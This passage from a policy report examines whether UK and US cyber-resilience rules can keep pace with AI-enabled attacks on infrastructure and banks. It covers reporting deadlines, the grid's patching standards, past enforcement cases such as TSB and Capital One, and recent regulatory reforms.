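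The strongest argument for the act is that CISA could connect attacks that look unrelated to each victim. If nine water companies report that intruders entered through the same remote-access product, CISA can warn every other company that uses it. But the 72-hour reporting deadline may well be too slow for this. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to take over the undefended Zero Energy test network. At that pace, an attacker working on one similar target at a time could take over four more before the first victim's report was due. An attacker could also run many agents at once.

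A shorter deadline would add to the burden of overlapping reporting requirements. A US utility can already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) explains. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The act lets an organisation skip the CISA report if it gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. Without such an agreement, a bank that had reported an incident to its federal supervisor within 36 hours would also have to report it to CISA.

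Meanwhile, CISA has improved its existing form. Mascellino reports that the agency now asks for detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This should make reports easier to compare. Companies also share warnings under a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the law for ten years and cited AI threats as a reason for urgency.

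### The electricity grid's patching cycle

US operators' duties to prepare depend on the rules of their sector, which vary a great deal. Pipeline companies follow security directives that the Transportation Security Administration began issuing after the Colonial attack. Larger water systems must assess their risks and write emergency plans but have few binding security standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued.

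The electricity grid has the most detailed standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards bind the owners and operators of power stations, high-voltage lines and control centres. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

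CIP-007, the patching standard, requires utilities to check at least once every 35 days which newly released security patches apply to systems whose loss would have a high or medium impact on the grid. They then have another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan to reduce the risk another way.

Suppose a utility completes a check on 1 March and a vendor releases a patch for a severe flaw on 2 March. The utility must complete its next check by 5 April and act by 10 May, 69 days after the release. Even then, it may adopt a plan instead of applying the patch. If attackers can exploit the flaw two days after the release, the utility could remain open to attack for 67 days while complying with CIP-007.

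The patching cycle is too slow for attacks like that, but utilities have better reasons than banks to patch slowly. A protective relay cuts power to a damaged line, and a faulty patch could cause it to black out a town or leave a damaged line live. Vendors often have to approve patches for their control equipment, and some machines can be restarted only when a power station shuts for maintenance. NERC CIP also requires utilities to keep these systems behind electronic barriers, so an attacker usually has to get through those before exploiting an unpatched relay.

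The 69-day exposure is hardest to justify for the barriers. Firewalls and remote-access servers face outwards, run ordinary software and are among the first things an AI agent would test. A utility could check for patches to these every day and fix severe flaws within three days, which would cut the longest exposure to those flaws from 69 days to four. It could keep the full cycle for relays deep inside a substation. CIP-007 allows this because its 35-day periods are maximums. But a utility with limited staff will tend to spend its money on meeting those maximums, because auditors check them.

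NERC could write the shorter limit into the standard, but not quickly. In January 2023 FERC ordered a new standard on monitoring for intruders inside utilities' networks. It approved the standard in June 2025, and the first compliance deadlines fall in 2028. A numerical limit is easy to enforce, but the current one was written for attackers who needed weeks, and several generations of AI models may be released before it is changed.

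Smaller sites are also a weakness. The patching cycle does not apply to low-impact systems, such as those at many small power stations and substations, because losing one would barely affect the grid. This exemption makes sense only if attackers can manage just a few sites at a time. An attacker with cheap AI agents could try to attack hundreds at once, and losing fifty small stations in the same hour could affect the grid as much as losing a large one.

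### What the security agencies have advised

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, who had warned that organisations had only months to prepare, gave advice on patching, legacy systems and access. The advice is not binding, but a UK regulator could use it to judge whether an operator's security measures are still appropriate. It would be less useful to a NERC auditor, because a utility that meets the 35-day limits complies with CIP-007 even if it doesn't follow the agencies' advice.

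Access controls, patching and legacy systems differ greatly in difficulty for infrastructure operators. A water company can restrict access within a month by removing old accounts, requiring a second login factor and turning off suppliers' remote connections when nobody is using them. Faster patching needs more staff and spare equipment for testing. Legacy systems take the longest to deal with, since a pump controller may be twenty years old and have another ten years of planned use. Access controls are therefore the best place to start, and they also protect machines that will never receive another patch.

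In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and that old "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. If the main duties in the UK bill take effect around 2028, that will be at about the end of the two-year period.

The FBI's warning of 5 December suggests that operators have less time than that. Newsweek reported the bureau as saying that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The targeted operators were not necessarily breached, and a campaign that uses AI to write deceptive emails is much less alarming than one in which an agent takes over a control room. Because CIRCIA's duties are still not in force, many American victims have no general obligation to report incidents to the federal government, so officials may be seeing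 only part of the activity.

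## How the rules have been enforced

As of early December 2026, no UK or US regulator appears to have publicly penalised a firm over cyber risk from frontier AI, and no firm appears to have been fined specifically under the UK operational resilience rules. Regulators in both countries have punished weak resilience and cybersecurity, mostly under broader or older rules, and those cases are the best guide to future ones.

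| Firm | Regulator and date | Penalty | What the firm breached | Time since the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | OCC, August 2020 | $80 million | Information security standards, and the ban on unsafe or unsound practices | 1 year |
| Carnival | NYDFS, June 2022 | $5 million | Part 500 duties on login, notice and certification | 3 years |
| TSB | FCA and PRA, December 2022 | £48.65 million | Broad duties of care and control | 4 years 8 months |
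| OneMain | NYDFS, May 2023 | $4.25 million | Part 500 duties on access, software and suppliers | – |
| Equifax Ltd | FCA, October 2023 | £11.2 million | Broad duties on control, fairness and communication | 6 years |
| First American | NYDFS, November 2023 | $1 million | Part 500 duties on policies and access | 4 years 6 months |
| Intercontinental Exchange | SEC, May 2024 | $10 million | Regulation SCI's duty of immediate notice | 3 years |
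| Vocalink | Bank of England, 2025 | £11.9 million | An order to fix weaknesses | – |
| Healthplex | NYDFS, August 2025 | $2 million | Part 500 duties on login and notice | Nearly 4 years |

The lack of a frontier AI case is weak evidence of what regulators intend, because cases take years. If its case took as long as TSB's, a bank that attackers shut down in April 2026, the month Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, would be fined in December 2030. UK firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their impact tolerances, so even a breach in April 2025 might not lead to a fine until late 2029.

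Public penalties are also rare. The FCA supervises about 42,000 firms. Irving (2026), in *FCA enforcement trends in 2025 and implications for 2026*, counted 22 FCA final notices in 2025, seven of them against banks, building societies or their employees. The FCA published general observations in March 2026 after reviewing firms' resilience self-assessments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026).

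### From a weakness to a sanction

Most weaknesses never reach the public stage.

| Step | UK | US federal bank agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Supervisors read self-assessments, test results and incident reports | Examiners review the bank's systems and records |
| Private finding | A letter with actions and deadlines | A matter requiring attention |
| Required remediation | A formal requirement that can restrict the bank's business | A compliance plan or written agreement |
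| Independent review | A skilled person, whom the bank pays | An outside consultant, usually under an order |
| Public sanction | A final notice with a fine or censure | An order, a fine or both |
| Action against individuals | A fine or a ban | A fine, removal from the job or a ban |

If a UK supervisor learned that the invented bank from earlier sections had a backlog of 1,280 vulnerabilities, the supervisor would probably start by sending a letter asking for a plan and a completion date. If the bank misses the date, the regulators can stop it from taking on new customers until it has fixed the flaws behind its payment service. They can also appoint a skilled person to check managers' account of the backlog.

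The regulator opens an enforcement investigation only if it suspects a breach that may deserve punishment. A bank that settles early gets 30% off its fine. If the bank contests the case, people who took no part in the investigation decide it, and the bank can then go to an independent tribunal. The Financial Services and Markets Act sets no maximum fine.

A US examiner would probably record the same backlog as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential finding that management has to address, so customers and investors rarely hear of it. If the bank makes too little progress, its regulator can use section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to fine it or order it to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice". In an extreme case, the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance. Most of these powers also cover violations of law, as the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters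 Requiring Attention* (2026) explains. For an unsafe or unsound practice, the middle of the three tiers of fines requires reckless conduct that also forms part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the bank a gain, so a single honest mistake with a patch would rarely qualify.

The SEC and NYDFS also move from an examination or investigation to a negotiated order. NYDFS gets extra leads from the incident notices and signed annual certifications that firms must send it.

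### Slow remediation

A flaw in a web application run by First American, a title insurer, let anyone with a link to one document read other people's documents by changing a few digits in the link. Many of the documents contained bank account or Social Security numbers. A penetration test found the flaw in December 2018, but staff misjudged how serious it was and did not fix it until a journalist reported it in May 2019.

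The case is a warning to any bank that searches its own code with a frontier model. The search produces a dated list of the vulnerabilities the bank knew about, and investigators will compare those dates with the dates of the fixes. A bank is still much safer with the list than without it, but it should have enough engineers to check the severity ratings before it starts a large search.

In 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall at Capital One to take data on about 106 million people in the US and Canada. The OCC found that the bank had moved important systems to the public cloud without first assessing the risks properly, and had then been slow to correct the problems. No software patch would have fixed the firewall's configuration. Errors like this one are the reason UK regulators now recommend exposure management.

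Vocalink, which Mastercard owns, runs the technology behind Faster Payments and much of the UK's other payment infrastructure. The Bank of England ordered it to fix weaknesses in its risk management and governance, and fined it for not fully complying in time, although the case involved no attack or outage. A firm under a formal order therefore has much less room to argue about what is "timely" than a firm that sets its own schedule. It should ask for a realistic date at the start and tell the regulator early if the work slips.

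### Suppliers, including parent companies

In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform provided by its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Morgan Lewis' *UK Financial Regulators Levy Nearly £50 Million in Fines* (2022) explains that the data moved successfully but the platform soon failed, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. According to LeapRate, the failure initially affected a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and some problems lasted until December.

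Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* reported that the regulators found TSB had organised the migration badly and had not managed the risks of relying on its critical supplier. No attacker caused the outage. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2022) cites Fundamental Rules 2 and 6, which require a firm to act with due skill and care and to control its affairs responsibly. It dates the breaches from December 2015, more than two years before the platform failed, so the PRA was punishing poor preparation as well as the outage.

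The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. Without the settlement discount, the total would have been £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England. The fines were a fairly small part of what the failure cost TSB, which also paid customers £32.7 million in redress and put its total costs after the migration at £330 million for 2018.

The PRA separately fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. Its *Final Notice* (2023) found that he breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. The Bank of England explained that Abarca had assured TSB's board that the supplier was ready without giving enough thought to whether he needed to investigate further. His breach ended on 22 April 2018, the weekend of the migration,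 so the PRA fined him for his conduct before the failure, not for how he handled it.

A senior manager would take a similar risk in 2027 by relying only on a software supplier's letter when telling the board that the supplier can patch severe flaws within two days. The dates on which the supplier patched its last ten severe flaws would be better evidence.

Equifax Ltd, the UK arm of the American credit reference company, had sent British consumers' data to its US parent for processing. In 2017 attackers broke into the parent's systems through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software framework, about two months after a patch became available. They gained access to the data of about 13.8 million people in the UK. The parent took six weeks to tell Equifax Ltd, and did so about five minutes before it told the public.

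The FCA criticised Equifax Ltd for not treating its relationship with its parent as outsourcing. Firms find it easy to trust companies in their own group and awkward to challenge them, and a subsidiary may have no contractual right to prompt warning of a problem. When attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a British subsidiary needs to know each day which severe flaws its parent has not yet patched on the systems that hold the subsidiary's data.

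OneMain, an American consumer lender, let some suppliers start work before it finished checking their security. It also kept passwords in a shared folder named "PASSWORDS". An AI agent that searches every folder would find it, even if a human intruder might have missed it among thousands of others.

### Late notice and false certification

In April 2021 an outside party told Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that an intruder might have used a previously unknown flaw in its remote-access system. Staff found malicious code on one device but did not tell compliance officials at the company's exchanges and clearing agencies for several days. The company took four days to conclude that the intrusion was trivial. According to the SEC, a firm can use Regulation SCI's exception for trivial intrusions only if it immediately concludes that the intrusion is trivial.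 Otherwise, it must give immediate notice.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners objected to a $10 million penalty for an incident that did so little harm. The penalty does look harsh for that intrusion, but the SEC needs early notice most when nobody yet knows how far an intruder has got, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage in four days. An exchange should telephone the SEC before deciding whether an intrusion was trivial.

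Healthplex, which administers dental insurance, took more than four months to report a 2021 intrusion that it should have reported within 72 hours. An employee had fallen for a phishing email, and the employee's account, which held more than 100,000 messages, lacked multi-factor authentication. NYDFS imposed a $2 million penalty and required Healthplex to hire an independent auditor to check its login controls.

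The cruise company Carnival came under Part 500 because it held licences to sell insurance in New York. It suffered four cyber incidents between 2019 and 2021. NYDFS found that Carnival's certifications of compliance for 2018, 2019 and 2020 were improper, partly because it lacked multi-factor login. The company gave up its insurance licences.

An improper certification adds a second violation to the original weakness. It is usually easier to prove because it depends on whether executives had evidence of compliance when they signed, while whether a bank patched quickly enough is a matter of judgement. Before the filing due in April 2027, executives should ask for the dates of repairs and a list of missed deadlines. Acknowledging a material failure, with a timetable for fixing it, is much safer than signing a false certificate.

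### How guidance becomes evidence

A British driver who ignores advice in the Highway Code commits no offence by doing so, but a court can consider the advice when deciding whether the driving was careless. The regulators' letters and statements on frontier AI can similarly serve as evidence that a danger was foreseeable. A bank that took 30 days to fix a severe flaw could still reply that it had isolated the system and could safely wait.

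Sidley says past consent orders have cited NYDFS's letters, and Greenberg Traurig describes a "well-established pattern" of non-binding guidance becoming the benchmark in examinations and enforcement. Neither firm names an order, so their statements do not show how often NYDFS relies on its letters or how much weight it gives them.

In February 2021, NYDFS sent insurers a letter warning that criminals were stealing personal data through online quote tools. From April, intruders used stolen passwords to take similar data through the insurer Travelers' website for agents, and Travelers did not notice for about seven months. Travelers settled with New York authorities for $1.55 million in 2024. In a case like this, NYDFS could use its letter to show that the insurer should have been watching for such thefts, but the violation would still be of Part 500.

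### The new federal test for unsafe banking

The OCC and the FDIC have made it harder for their examiners to act on operational weaknesses. Their October 2025 proposal became a final rule on 27 August 2026 and took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the first time, and sets a slightly lower threshold for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA) than for finding such a practice.

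| Element | Unsafe or unsound practice | MRA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | Same |
| Harm | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Same |
| Chance of future harm | Likely, if the practice continues | Reasonably expected under current or foreseeable conditions |
| Other grounds | Material financial harm that has already happened | The same, or an actual violation of banking law |

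An examiner who finds a weakness below both thresholds can make a "supervisory observation". The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that the bank decides whether to act on it and need not show it to the board.

The OCC and FDIC wrote that cyber weaknesses can still qualify, depending on the severity and likelihood of financial harm and on any other controls that reduce the danger. They gave unsupported operating systems and poor patch management as examples of weaknesses that other controls may not readily offset. OCC examiners had reported both problems at banks in June, and an examiner worried about AI-driven attacks could cite the agencies' statement about them.

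Supporters told the agencies that a high proportion of findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. The engineers who answer examiners' questions may also be the ones who install patches, so they could fix more flaws if examiners stopped asking them to rewrite procedures that already work. The American Action Forum (2026) also argues that the rule reduces examiner overreach and improves consistency, but warns that little may change unless supervisors change their habits.

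Critics argued that examiners would often step in too late if they had to wait until harm was likely, and that the test neglects improbable but severe risks. A major cyberattack used to be a good example of such a risk. Suppose slow patching gives a bank a 5% chance each year of an attack that would wipe out a tenth of its capital. An attack is unlikely this year, but the definition concerns what is likely if the practice continues, and the chance of at least one attack passes 50% in the fourteenth year. The agencies declined to set a percentage or a time horizon, so an examiner and a bank could both claim to be right. If frontier AI raised the annual chance to 30%, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in the second year, and the examiner would have a much stronger argument than the bank.

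The critics' objection about harm to others is stronger. The rule counts only harm to the bank's own finances or to the insurance fund, so it has the same gap as the agencies' third-party proposal. An outage can hurt many customers while costing a large bank very little. In response to concerns about systemic risk, the agencies wrote that it was not the focus of these powers. A flaw that many banks share could threaten the payment system without being likely to materially harm any one of them.

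The Capital One case shows how uncertain the outcome could be. The bank later paid $190 million to settle customers' claims, about 3% of its 2019 profit. It is debatable whether that is material, although the new rule lowers the threshold for larger and riskier banks. In a similar case today, the OCC could still demand a plan under its information security standards, which the rule leaves in place. But it would then usually have to wait for the bank to break an order before fining it, which would give attackers longer to use the weakness.

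The rule also stops examiners from criticising a bank only because similar banks do more. The agencies agreed that prudent operation does not require "best practices", including those they see at similar banks. If nine of ten large banks fix severe flaws within three days, an examiner who criticises the tenth would have to explain why its slower schedule is imprudent and threatens its finances.

The definition does not apply to individuals. The agencies had proposed that it should, but dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely materially harm a large bank. Executives therefore remain subject to the older, broader standard. In principle, the OCC could act against a chief information security officer over a practice that no longer counts as unsafe or unsound for the bank itself.

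The FDIC has also said it will review outstanding findings from its previous system and either turn them into MRAs or close them (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A bank should still fix a patching problem if the FDIC closes the finding, since attackers could still exploit it.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The rule does not affect New York's Part 500, so NYDFS can still penalise a state-chartered bank for slow remediation without showing that the delay threatened the bank's finances.

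### Senior managers in the UK

UK regulators are also reducing some of their checks, but mainly those on people. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the most senior managers before they start work, and firms certify each year that certain other staff, such as some heads of department, are fit for their jobs.

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA proposed abolishing the second layer, which covers about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior roles, larger firms would notify the regulators instead of seeking prior approval. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

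HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* presents the reform as a way to lighten the burden on firms while keeping strong individual accountability. The FCA estimates that the reform would save firms £229.9 million a year. The LMA, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has called for faster implementation (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

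Lawyers have warned that replacing approval of senior managers with notice could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA acknowledges that the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent problems.

For cyber resilience, the loss of information probably matters more than the loss of approval. Vetting can reveal past dishonesty, but it would not have shown how TSB's chief information officer would handle one supplier's assurances two years later. Information about staff below the top level could be more useful. Under the proposals, firms would report disciplinary cases against most of these staff only if they ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to report them. If a bank disciplined several engineers for bypassing security checks to patch faster,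 the regulators might not learn of the pattern until well after an attacker had exploited it.

The proposals keep the conduct rule that the PRA used against Abarca, and firms would still have to check that staff are competent. Senior managers with notice-only appointments would remain responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. A manager responsible for technology should therefore keep a record of the fixes, money and staff they asked for and what the board decided. If an attacker later exploits a flaw that the board chose to leave unfixed, that record will help the regulators decide who failed to act reasonably.
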